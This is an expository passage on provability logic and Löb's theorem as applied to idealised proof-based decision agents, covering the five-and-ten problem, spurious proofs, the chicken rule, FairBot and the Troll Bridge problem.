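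Hakli and Negri also discuss another approach, which allows necessitation under assumptions but weakens the deduction theorem. If a derivation of B from A applies necessitation m times to formulas that depend on A, the weakened theorem shows only that A, □A, □□A and so on, up to m boxes, together imply B. Löb's proof from S applies necessitation in this way once, at line 12, so its conclusion should be (S ∧ □S) → C, but the puzzle leaves out □S. The conclusion with □S is correct because □S gives □C by the internal form of Löb's theorem, and S then gives C.

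In a model with ranked worlds, □S is a separate assumption from S, because S can be true at one world and false at a lower one. Con(PA), for example, is true at rank 1 but false at rank 0, so □Con(PA) is false at rank 1. *Logic of the Ontological Argument* (2022) distinguishes local assumptions, which hold at a particular world, from global assumptions, which hold throughout a model, and allows necessitation only for global ones.

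One can even have every sentence □A → A as an axiom, as long as necessitation does not apply to these axioms. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes GLS, a system of provability logic that works in this way. If necessitation did apply, GLS would be inconsistent:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, which is one of the axioms.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
3. □⊥, by Löb's axiom.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

### Adding the invalid form to PA

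Adding the invalid form to PA as an axiom for every C would make PA unsound but not inconsistent, even though the puzzle uses that form to derive 2 = 1.

When C is ⊥, the invalid form is (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, or ¬¬□⊥. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, point out that in classical logic this reduces to □⊥. Conversely, □⊥ implies □C for every C, since an inconsistent PA proves everything, and □C implies "□C or C", which is classically equivalent to the invalid form. So adding every instance of the invalid form to PA is the same as adding the single axiom □⊥, which gives PA + ¬Con(PA), the consistent but false theory from the first section.

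In this theory, the first three lines of the puzzle prove only that 2 = 1 *has a proof in PA*. That is false, but it does not contradict anything else the theory proves. To derive 2 = 1 itself, we must add line 4, that 2 = 1 has no proof. Line 4 is true, but PA does not prove it. PA stays consistent if we add either the invalid form or line 4, but not if we add both.

The invalid form is also equivalent to the principle that every truth is provable (φ → □φ for every φ). Visser and Zoethout derive each from the other in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018).

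- Suppose φ → □φ holds for every φ, and assume □C → C. Then □(□C → C) holds too, so the internal form gives □C. With □C → C, this gives C.
- Suppose the invalid form holds for every C, and assume A. Let C be A ∧ □A. Then □C implies □A, and we already have A, so □C → C. The invalid form gives C, and therefore □A.

So the puzzle's mistake at line 12, where it treats an assumption as provable, is as strong as the false conclusion it leads to.

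Some constructive logics can accommodate the principle. Constructive logic does not allow the step from ¬¬A to A, so □⊥ does not follow from ¬¬□⊥. Visser and Litak study constructive logics that include the invalid form and are still of interest. Visser and Zoethout describe consistent constructive theories of arithmetic that prove φ → □φ for every sentence φ, where □ stands for provability in the theory itself. PA and the agents' proof systems here are classical.

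### Using Löb's theorem under an assumption

Agents that reason from assumed actions need a version of Löb's theorem for conditionals. Suppose that PA proves

A → (□B → B).

Löb's theorem requires a proof of □B → B that does not depend on an assumption A. An argument therefore repeats the puzzle's mistake if it assumes A, derives □B → B, concludes B by Löb's theorem, and infers A → B. An informal proof of the Troll Bridge result contains the same gap.

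For a counterexample, let A be the sentence □B → B. Then A → (□B → B) is A → A, which PA proves for every B. But A → B is (□B → B) → B, the invalid form. If B is ⊥, then A is Con(PA), and PA would prove its own inconsistency.

There is a correct version, which puts the assumption inside the box:

If PA ⊢ A → (□(A → B) → B), then PA ⊢ A → B.

The proof applies Löb's theorem to the whole conditional A → B instead of to B.

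1. PA ⊢ A → (□(A → B) → B). This is the hypothesis.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (A → B), from line 1 by changing the order of the two conditions.
3. PA ⊢ A → B, by Löb's theorem with A → B as C.

Löb's theorem applies at line 3 because line 2 is a theorem of PA and no assumption is in force.

By the deduction theorem, PA proves A → B exactly when PA + A proves B. So □(A → B) means that B has a proof that may use A, while □B means that B has a proof without A. The correct version is Löb's theorem for PA + A, with □ meaning provability in PA + A. More generally, according to Visser and Zoethout, if a theory U proves "if T proves B, then B", then U proves B as long as T proves everything that U proves. In the incorrect version, U is PA + A and T is PA, so T does not prove everything that U proves unless A is a theorem of PA.

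In the counterexample with A = Con(PA) and B = ⊥, the correct version would require PA to prove

Con(PA) → ¬□¬Con(PA).

This means that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own inconsistency. This statement is true, but PA does not prove it. If PA did, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The rule therefore does not apply, and no false conclusion follows.

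The incorrect version does work for any assumption A such that PA proves A → □A. Suppose PA ⊢ A → (□B → B) for such an A, and reason in PA.

1. Suppose A and □(A → B).
2. A gives □A.
3. Condition 2 then gives □B.
4. A and □B give B.
5. Discharge the assumptions: A → (□(A → B) → B).

Line 5 is the hypothesis of the correct version, so PA ⊢ A → B. PA proves A → □A for every Σ1 sentence A, and "this program halts with output 1" is a Σ1 sentence. The simpler rule therefore works when we assume that an ordinary program takes a certain action. The counterexample works because Con(PA) is not equivalent in PA to any Σ1 sentence. The exception may not cover idealised agents with unlimited proof searches. Such an agent may take an action because no proof of some sentence exists, and PA may be unable to prove that no such proof exists.

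## The choice between five and ten dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets. It should take the $10, but a proof-based agent with a reasonable-looking design can take the $5, because there is a valid proof that it gets nothing if it takes the $10.

The simplest agent of this kind looks for a proof of a single sentence, φ:

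(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

Here A is the agent's action and U is its utility, so φ means that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. The environment and the agent are two short programs:

```
def U():
  return A()

def A():
  if PA proves φ:
    return 5
  else:
    return 10
```

The agent is idealised. It has an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so it always reaches a decision. (A program that searches for proofs up to some limit behaves in the same way if the limit is high enough.)

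This design looks cautious because the agent takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it has a proof that the $5 is better. Since the agent receives whichever amount it takes, one wouldn't expect such a proof to exist.

### Why the agent takes the $5

Reason in PA:

1. Suppose □φ.
2. By the agent's code, A = 5.
3. By the environment's code, U = 5. So A = 5 → U = 5.
4. Since A = 5, it is false that A = 10. So A = 10 → U = 0.
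5. Lines 3 and 4 give φ.
6. Discharge the assumption: □φ → φ.

Line 6 is a theorem of PA and no longer depends on any assumption, so Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ φ. The oracle therefore answers yes, and the agent takes the $5.

Line 4 uses only the ordinary meaning of the arrow. The conditional A = 10 → U = 0 is spurious, in that PA proves it only because the agent does not take the $10. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the proof of φ a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth little, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this sounds circular, but it is logically correct.

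Their own agent is less specialised. It looks for a proof of any sentence of the form (A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), where x and y are 0, 5 or 10 and x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Since φ is one of these sentences, the six lines above apply to this agent too.

### The agent's action as a Henkin sentence

For these two programs, φ is a complicated way to write A = 5. If A = 5, then φ holds, by lines 3 to 5. If A = 10, then U = 10, so the second half of φ is false. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ φ ↔ A = 5. By necessitation and condition 2, PA also proves □φ ↔ □(A = 5). The agent's code makes A = 5 equivalent to □φ, and therefore

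PA ⊢ A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5).

"A = 5" is thus a Henkin sentence, and the amounts of money no longer appear in it.

Löb's theorem shows that φ has a proof, although the opposite answer seems just as coherent at first, as with Henkin's original question. If φ had no proof, the agent would take the $10 and φ would be false, so we would expect a sound system not to prove it.

PA proves A ≠ 10, so it proves A = 10 → U = x for every x, including 0, 10 and 1,000,000. This does not make PA inconsistent, since PA is sound and so does not prove A = 10.

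More thinking does not help this agent. It could go on to prove A = 10 → U = 10, but φ would still be a theorem, so its code would still require it to take the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty about its own actions may not protect an agent from the problem. People often suggest that it protects real agents, which are never certain what they will do. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly, for example, may not know whether its hardware will fail. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its uncertainty gives it a definite estimate of how going right would turn out, but the estimate is bad because the agent expects to be malfunctioning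 if it goes right, whatever the path itself is like.

### Reversing the search

Now suppose that the agent looks for a proof that the $10 is better, and takes the $5 by default. Let ψ be the sentence

(A = 10 → U = 10) ∧ (A = 5 → U = 0).

The agent takes the $10 if PA proves ψ. If ψ has a proof, then A = 10, so U = 10 and the first half of ψ is true. The second half is true because A = 5 is false. So PA proves □ψ → ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ψ, so the agent takes the $10.

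It makes the right choice, but not because the $10 is worth more. The proof of ψ never uses what the environment pays for the $5, so this agent would still take the $10 if the environment paid $1,000 for taking the $5. A = 5 → U = 0 is as spurious as A = 10 → U = 0 was for the other agent, but it does no harm in the original problem because the $5 is the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a person who is about to take the $10 and thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. The person still gets the $10 despite this absurd prediction.

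They also admit that they "slightly cheated" in setting up their example. Although the environment treats the two bills alike apart from their value, the agent is coded to take one if it finds a proof and the other by default.

### Where the problem came from

The problem grew out of online discussions of decision theory in 2009. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the philosopher Gary Drescher described an agent with numbered actions, where action 1 is worth 1, action 2 is worth 2, and so on. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, the agent considers action 6. It reasons that it always picks the best action, so if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that it is worth 6. Drescher concluded that an agent must leave out some facts when it reasons about an action it might take, and that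 different decision theories leave out different facts.

In the version with money, an agent similarly supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger amount, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. This informal argument relies on the agent's belief that it chooses well, whereas the proof of φ uses only the code of the two programs.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. Vladimir Nesov and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal example. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, provided one in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

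In Slepnev's environment, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. His agent receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u and that not taking it yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself.

The proof has to be about what the agent does when it receives that same proof. It cannot contain a full copy of itself, since it would then be longer than itself. Slepnev therefore has it refer to a program Q that outputs the proof, so that A(Q()) is the agent's action when its input comes from Q. Let X be the sentence

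(A(Q()) = 1 → U = 5) ∧ (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5).

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then outputs it. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the environment pays 5. Both halves of X are then true. PA can prove all this, so it proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

The agent rejects every invalid proof. Nesov commented that Q differs from a normal proof search only in what it ignores. A normal search would accept any proof that settles which action is best, but Q accepts only a proof of X. Slepnev concluded that this type of agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can make it take arbitrary actions.

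Such a source can arise without anyone designing it. Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the part of the environment that pays 10. A proof that the better action pays 10 must then work through that computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof of X can ignore that part of the environment, so it stays about the same length. An agent that first considers the actions with the shortest proofs could then find the spurious one. If the long computation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

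### Agents that compare actions

Some proof-based agents avoid this problem. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein considers an agent that only needs a good enough result. For example, it might take an action only if it has a proof that the action leads to a utility of at least 7. Such a proof can't be misleading in the same way, because the agent actually takes the action. If the proof system is sound, the agent therefore gets a utility of at least 7. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent takes the $10.

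An agent that tries to maximize utility has to compare its actions, so it also needs proofs about actions it will not take. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, but Fallenstein points out that the problem still arises for a "meliorizer", an agent that gives up its fallback action only for a provable improvement. The agent at the start of this section is a meliorizer whose fallback is to take the $10.

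### Which proof comes first?

Many proof-based agents do not search for one particular sentence. They go through proofs until they find one that ranks the two actions, and then they take the better action. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, argues that the Löbian proof fails for such an agent at the step from □φ to A = 5. A proof of φ might exist, but the agent might first find a proof of the opposite ranking, such as

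(A = 5 → U = 0) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 10),

and take the $10. To derive A = 5 from □φ, PA would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier.

The step is valid if the agent searches only for φ. But according to the post, this means the programmer has hard-coded the agent to look for an arbitrary sentence, so its poor performance is not very interesting.

The objection to the step is correct. Slepnev made the same objection in 2012, when a reader proposed an environment meant to mislead an agent that acts on the first proof it finds. The Löbian proof cannot work for every search order, because the same proof with the bills exchanged would then show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would prove both A = 5 and A = 10.

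However, an agent can have the problem without being hard-coded to look for φ. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, a MIRI report, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent that goes through the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order. For each utility, the agent asks its oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to it, and it records the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action, which we can let be taking the $10.

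Suppose that the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. Reason in PA:

1. Suppose □(A ≠ 10).
2. Then □(A = 10 → U = 0), because A ≠ 10 implies this conditional.
3. The agent asks about 0 first for the $10, so it records 0.
4. The environment's code gives a proof of A = 5 → U = 5. The agent asks about 5 first for the $5, so it records 5.
5. Since 5 is greater than 0, A = 5, and therefore A ≠ 10.
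6. Discharge the assumption: □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5. In its code, only the order of the two lists favours the $5. Lines 3 and 4 are valid because PA can prove facts about this order. Without those facts, we would know that certain proofs exist, but not that the agent acts on them.

Benson-Tilsen also shows that, whatever the lists, for each action the agent records either the true utility or the first utility on the list. Suppose it records a false utility for the $10. PA then proves one conditional that gives the $10 its true utility and another that gives it the false one, so PA proves A ≠ 10. It follows that PA proves A = 10 → U = x for every x, so the agent got a yes to its first question about the $10 and recorded the first utility on the list. The rest of the list therefore makes no difference to what the agent does.

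In the five-and-ten problem, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility on the list for the $10 is less than 5 and also less than the first utility on the list for the $5. If the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine cases:

| | List for the $10 starts with 0 | List for the $10 starts with 5 | List for the $10 starts with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
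| **List for the $5 starts with 0** | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| **List for the $5 starts with 5** | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| **List for the $5 starts with 10** | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

The agent takes the $10 in seven of the nine cases, but sometimes for a spurious reason. For example, if both lists start with 0, PA proves A ≠ 5, and the agent records 0 for the $5. The agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever utilities the environment assigns, only if every list starts with the highest possible utility or something higher. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action that PA proves it will not take.

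The objection is correct only in that an agent that acts on the first proof it finds need not take the $5. In the simple environment above, an agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10, because it can easily prove from the environment's code that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant warn, as Slepnev did, that spurious proofs can also be short. If we replace the environment with one that provably pays the same but is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious. The agent's choice then depends on the order in which its theorem prover tries proofs, which a programmer would normally expect to affect only how long the search takes.

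It is less clear whether one can design an environment that forces an agent trying proofs in order of length to find a spurious one first. Orthonormal asked this in the comments on Slepnev's post. Slepnev did not know, and later attempts produced no proof that the participants agreed on.

### FairBot

Two copies of FairBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason that the agent above takes the $5. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a Henkin sentence, like "A = 5". Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev, note that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible at first. The two copies cooperate because cooperation is the action FairBot takes when it finds a proof. Another program could defect if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. Two copies of that program would defect, by the same use of Löb's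 theorem.

FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent then actually cooperates, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. By contrast, the agent that takes the $5 relies on a proof of A = 10 → U = 0, a conditional about an action it does not take. If PA is sound, this conditional is true, but it is true whenever the agent takes the $5, however much the $10 is worth.

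## An agent that does whatever it is proved not to do

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent goes wrong because PA proves that it will not take the $10. Vladimir Nesov's remedy prevents such proofs. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action and, if so, takes that action at once.

This is the chicken rule. If PA is sound, it never proves A ≠ a for an action a of such an agent, because the agent would then take a and the theorem would be false. Slepnev presented the agent in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and called its first step "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov commented that he had found the rule in April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later published his own account, *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). With PA as the proof system,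 the agent is this program:

```
def A():
  for each action a:
    if PA proves A ≠ a:
      return a
  for each action a:
    find a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u
    if there is none, give up
  return the action with the highest utility found
```

### Why the agent needs an oracle

To get past the first loop, the agent has to establish that PA does *not* prove A ≠ a. An ordinary program can search through all possible proofs, but the search never ends if there is no proof of A ≠ a. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program halts. The agent uses it only to check whether an exhaustive search for a proof of some sentence would halt. That sentence may be about programs that use the oracle, such as the agent, but the search itself doesn't use the oracle.

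Limiting the length of proofs would also end the search, but Slepnev objects that the limit would be an arbitrary constant that nothing in the environment's code determines. In his talk *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost", and does not aim to build an efficient algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein defend the oracle in the same way in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, since their agent is meant to define the best action, not to be a practical program.

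The oracle also keeps PA from proving what the agent does. PA proves what any halting ordinary program returns, so if A were such a program and returned 10, PA would prove A ≠ 5. The chicken rule would then require the agent to take the $5 instead. So no ordinary program can follow the rule without a limit on proof length. With an oracle, the agent's run depends on answers such as "there is no proof of A ≠ 5", which PA may be unable to verify. "A = 10" is no longer a Σ1 sentence, and PA can fail to prove it even though it is true.

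### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. Action 1 is to take only the box that may hold 1,000,000, and action 2 is to take both boxes.

```
def U():
  box1 = 1000
  box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
  return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to A represents the prediction that determines what goes into the second box. The other call is the agent's actual choice. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box:

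1. PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000, both from the code of U alone.
2. If PA is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved A = 1 → U = 42. Together with the first lemma, this would give A ≠ 1. The agent would then take action 1 because of the chicken rule, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument works for action 2.

The chicken rule never applies if PA is sound, so the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. One reader asked why a program that always returns 1 would not be enough. Slepnev replied that his agent works in many environments, because it only needs PA to prove some utility for each action. He expects this to happen in "fair" problems, where the utility depends only on the action. For example, two identical agents of this kind cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

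PA cannot prove the second lemma, because this would amount to proving Con(PA), as with DefectBot.

Another reader argued that the result defeats itself, because we have proved A = 1, which implies A ≠ 2, so the chicken rule should make the agent take both boxes. But the rule applies only to what PA proves. Our argument assumes that PA is sound, so it belongs to a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. If the agent searched that stronger theory instead, we would have to assume that this theory is sound as well.

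### Five and ten dollars again

Suppose this agent faces the five-and-ten problem, and its first loop tests the $5 before the $10. We can determine its action using ranked worlds, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains why this method applies to programs with an oracle. The agent learns about its own action only by asking what PA proves, so the action appears only inside boxes in the formula for its code, as the method requires. The environment can run the agent, so the action may also appear outside boxes in the environment's formula.

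- **Rank 0.** □φ is true for every φ, so □(A ≠ 5) is true. The agent takes the $5 because of the chicken rule.
- **Rank 1.** □(A ≠ 5) is false, because the agent takes the $5 at rank 0. □(A ≠ 10) is true, so the agent takes the $10, again because of the chicken rule.
- **Rank 2 and above.** The agent takes each bill at some lower rank, so neither test succeeds. It finds A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10, compares the two utilities, and takes the $10.

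The agent takes the $10 at all high enough ranks, so it really takes the $10. The sentence A = 5 is true only at rank 0, like □⊥. PA therefore proves that the two are equivalent, and in particular

PA ⊢ A = 5 → □⊥.

That is, PA proves that if the agent takes the $5, PA is inconsistent. We can also derive this without ranked worlds. Reason in PA:

1. Suppose A = 5.
2. Suppose the agent chose the $5 by comparing utilities. Then PA refutes neither action, so the only utilities it proves are 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10. The agent would have taken the $10, which is a contradiction.
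3. So the agent took the $5 because of the chicken rule, which means □(A ≠ 5).
4. Condition 3 gives □□(A ≠ 5).
5. By the agent's code, □(A ≠ 5) → A = 5. This is a theorem of PA, so necessitation and condition 2 give □□(A ≠ 5) → □(A = 5).
6. Lines 4 and 5 give □(A = 5). With line 3, this gives □⊥.
7. Discharge the assumption: A = 5 → □⊥.

The agent takes the $5 only if PA proves that it won't, and lines 4 to 6 show that PA would be inconsistent if such a proof existed.

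PA nevertheless proves only the correct utility for taking the $5. The statements A = 5 → U = 10 and A = 5 → U = 0 are both false at rank 0, where the agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so PA proves neither. By contrast, PA proves that the agent in the previous section that searches for φ does not take the $10, and so proves every utility for taking the $10.

Here A = 5 is false, but PA does not refute it. PA + (A = 5) is the same theory as PA + ¬Con(PA), the consistent but unsound theory from the first section, so assuming the untaken action implies that PA is inconsistent. In this theory, the environment still pays $5 for taking the $5, because its code depends only on the action. The implied inconsistency would affect the payoff if the payoff depended on whether PA is consistent, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

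### Inconsistent or only unsound

Slepnev's post originally claimed that if PA proved A ≠ a, the chicken rule would make PA inconsistent. A reader called Misha objected, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound". The original claim is correct for the action the agent tests first, but not for the second.

Suppose PA proved A ≠ 5. Then it would also prove □(A ≠ 5), by necessitation. Taking the $5 is the first action the agent tests, so the agent's code implies □(A ≠ 5) → A = 5. PA would therefore prove both A = 5 and A ≠ 5.

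Suppose PA proved A ≠ 10, but not A ≠ 5. The agent would take the $10, so A ≠ 10 would be false. PA would also prove □(A ≠ 10), but it could not derive A = 10. To do that, it would also have to prove ¬□(A ≠ 5), because the agent only gets to its second test if the first one fails. But ¬□(A ≠ 5) implies Con(PA), which PA does not prove if it is consistent.

In the ranked worlds, □(A ≠ 10) is true at ranks 0 and 1, the same ranks as □□⊥. So PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10 exactly when PA proves its own inconsistency. The comments on Slepnev's post include an equivalent result for two actions, in which a proof that the agent doesn't take the second action implies that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. The chicken rule therefore never applies if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness.

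A consistent system can refute the second action if the agent searches for proofs in T = PA + ¬Con(PA) instead of PA. T proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves A ≠ 5. So T proves that the agent takes the $5, and hence that A ≠ 10. Since T is in fact consistent, it does not prove A ≠ 5. The first test therefore fails and the second succeeds, so the agent takes the $10, even though T proves that it takes the $5.

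The agent makes the right choice here only by luck. If it tested the $10 first, the same reasoning with the bills exchanged would make it take the $5.

### The order of the tests

If an agent uses PA, the order of the tests affects what PA proves about the bill the agent leaves, but not which bill it takes.

| First test | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | takes $5 (chicken rule) | takes $10 (chicken rule) | takes $10 (higher utility) |
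| $10 | takes $10 (chicken rule) | takes $5 (chicken rule) | takes $10 (higher utility) |

If the agent tests the $10 first, A = 5 is true only at rank 1. PA then proves A = 5 → Con(PA), the opposite of the earlier result. It also proves A = 5 → □□⊥, so taking the $5 would mean that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. This is false too, because PA is sound.

The order in which an agent tests its actions matters more when two agents interact. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents are identical except that one tests defection first and the other tests cooperation first.

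| First test | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection | defects, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 0 | defects, gets 1 | gives up |
| Cooperation | cooperates, gets 0 | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 1 | gives up |

At ranks 0 and 1, both agents follow the chicken rule, and their different orders make them take opposite actions. At rank 2, each agent finds that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect and get 1. From rank 3 on, both agents give up because neither can find a utility for defecting, which yields 3 at one lower rank and 1 at another.

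If both agents tested defection first, they would both defect at rank 0 and both cooperate at every higher rank. The difference in testing order prevents them from cooperating, even though it looks like an implementation detail and concerns a rule that neither agent ever applies in reality.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. In the five-and-ten problem with the $5 tested first, PA + Con(PA) proves A = 10, so anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can predict the agent's choice, but the agent cannot do so in PA. Benson-Tilsen also considers it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule, and points out that the rule does not extend easily to agents that use probabilities.

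A rule that looks less strange is to ignore any action that PA proves the agent won't take, and choose the best of the rest. A reader suggested this in the comments on Slepnev's post. The reply was that such an agent lets the proof system determine its action, and asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" instead of asking what it should do.

The five-and-ten problem shows this criticism is correct. Suppose the agent takes the $5 by default if PA refutes both actions. Then it takes the $5 at rank 0. At rank 1, PA refutes the $10 but not the $5, so the agent takes the $5 again, as it does at every higher rank. PA therefore proves A = 5, and the agent takes the $5. If the default were the $10, the agent would take the $10, even if the environment paid less for it.

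### Doing without the rule

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev later described an agent without a separate chicken rule. It collects *all* provable statements that an action leads to an outcome, and takes an action that provably leads to the best outcome on this list. A commenter noted that the chicken rule "is gone now" and asked why anyone needed it. According to one reply, the 2011 agent needed it because it looked for only one utility per action. Without the rule, that agent could find a spurious low utility and never find the correct one.

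Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome.

Suppose PA proved that this agent will not take action a. PA would then also prove the spurious conditional that a leads to the best possible outcome, so the agent would take either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent does not take a, so it takes the other action and gets the best outcome. Therefore, either the agent gets the best possible outcome, or PA refutes none of its actions and there are no spurious conditionals.

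This agent still plays chicken implicitly, as another comment on Slepnev's later post points out, because it would want to take any action that PA refuted. In the five-and-ten problem, the result depends on which bill the agent asks about first:

- If it asks about the $5 first, it takes the $5 at rank 0, where PA appears to prove that the $5 yields 10. At rank 1 and above, it takes the $10. So PA again proves A = 5 → □⊥, although the agent has no explicit chicken rule.
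- If it asks about the $10 first, it takes the $10 at every rank, because A = 10 → U = 10 is true at every rank. So PA proves A = 10, and the agent can predict its own choice. PA also proves the spurious conditional A = 5 → U = 10, which does no harm because the agent already gets the best outcome.

The second case partly answers Benson-Tilsen's first objection, since this agent chooses well even though PA proves what it will do. But the guarantee applies only when the agent evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. If we use the same search to find the best action for this program, and check Med before High, the result is Med. The program returns Low whatever the search finds, so PA proves that it does not return Med, and therefore that Med would yield 3.

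## The Troll Bridge problem

An agent wants to cross a river by a bridge that has a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade across, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than being on it when it explodes. Demski tells this story in the forum post *Troll Bridge* and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose earlier post stated the example only in mathematical terms.

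In the formal version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent. The agent receives 10 for crossing if PA is consistent, −10 for crossing if PA is inconsistent, and 0 for not crossing.

```
def U():
  if A() == cross:
    if PA proves ⊥:
      return -10
    else:
      return 10
  else:
    return 0
```

The simplest agent for this problem crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing pays 10:

```
def A():
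  if PA proves "A = cross → U = 10":
    return cross
  else:
    return stay
```

This agent comes from Eisenstat's earlier version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It needs only one test because the other action has a known payoff. If the agent can't prove that crossing yields 10, it has no reason to search further. Both programs use an oracle for what PA proves, as in the previous sections.

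PA is consistent, so the troll would do nothing if the agent crossed. But PA proves that crossing leads to the explosion, so the agent does not cross.

### The derivation

Write "cross" for the sentence A = cross, and reason in PA:

1. Suppose □(cross → U = −10).
2. Suppose also cross.
3. By the agent's code, □(cross → U = 10).
4. Lines 1 and 3 give □¬cross, since U cannot be both −10 and 10.
5. Condition 3 and line 3 give □□(cross → U = 10).
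6. By the agent's code, □(cross → U = 10) → cross. This is a theorem of PA, so necessitation and condition 2 give □□(cross → U = 10) → □cross.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give □cross.
8. Lines 4 and 7 give □⊥.
9. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so by the environment's code, U = −10.
10. Discharge the second assumption: cross → U = −10.
11. Discharge the first assumption: □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).

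Line 11 is a theorem of PA and has the form □C → C, where C is the whole conditional cross → U = −10. Löb's theorem therefore gives

PA ⊢ cross → U = −10.

The agent would still cross if PA also proved cross → U = 10. But then PA would prove ¬cross while the agent crossed, which is impossible because PA is sound. So the agent stays and gets 0.

Line 3 follows from assuming that the program returns "cross" and looking for the line of code that could have returned it. This doesn't require predicting what the program does, which answers one reader's question about how anyone can draw conclusions from an agent's source code without solving the halting problem.

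### From two conditionals to an inconsistency

The proof in *Troll Bridge* is shorter than this one and skips a step. From the assumption that PA proves both cross → U = −10 and a better utility for crossing, *Troll Bridge* concludes directly that PA is inconsistent, "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10". But the two conditionals contradict each other only if the agent crosses, so together they imply ¬cross, which a consistent system can prove.

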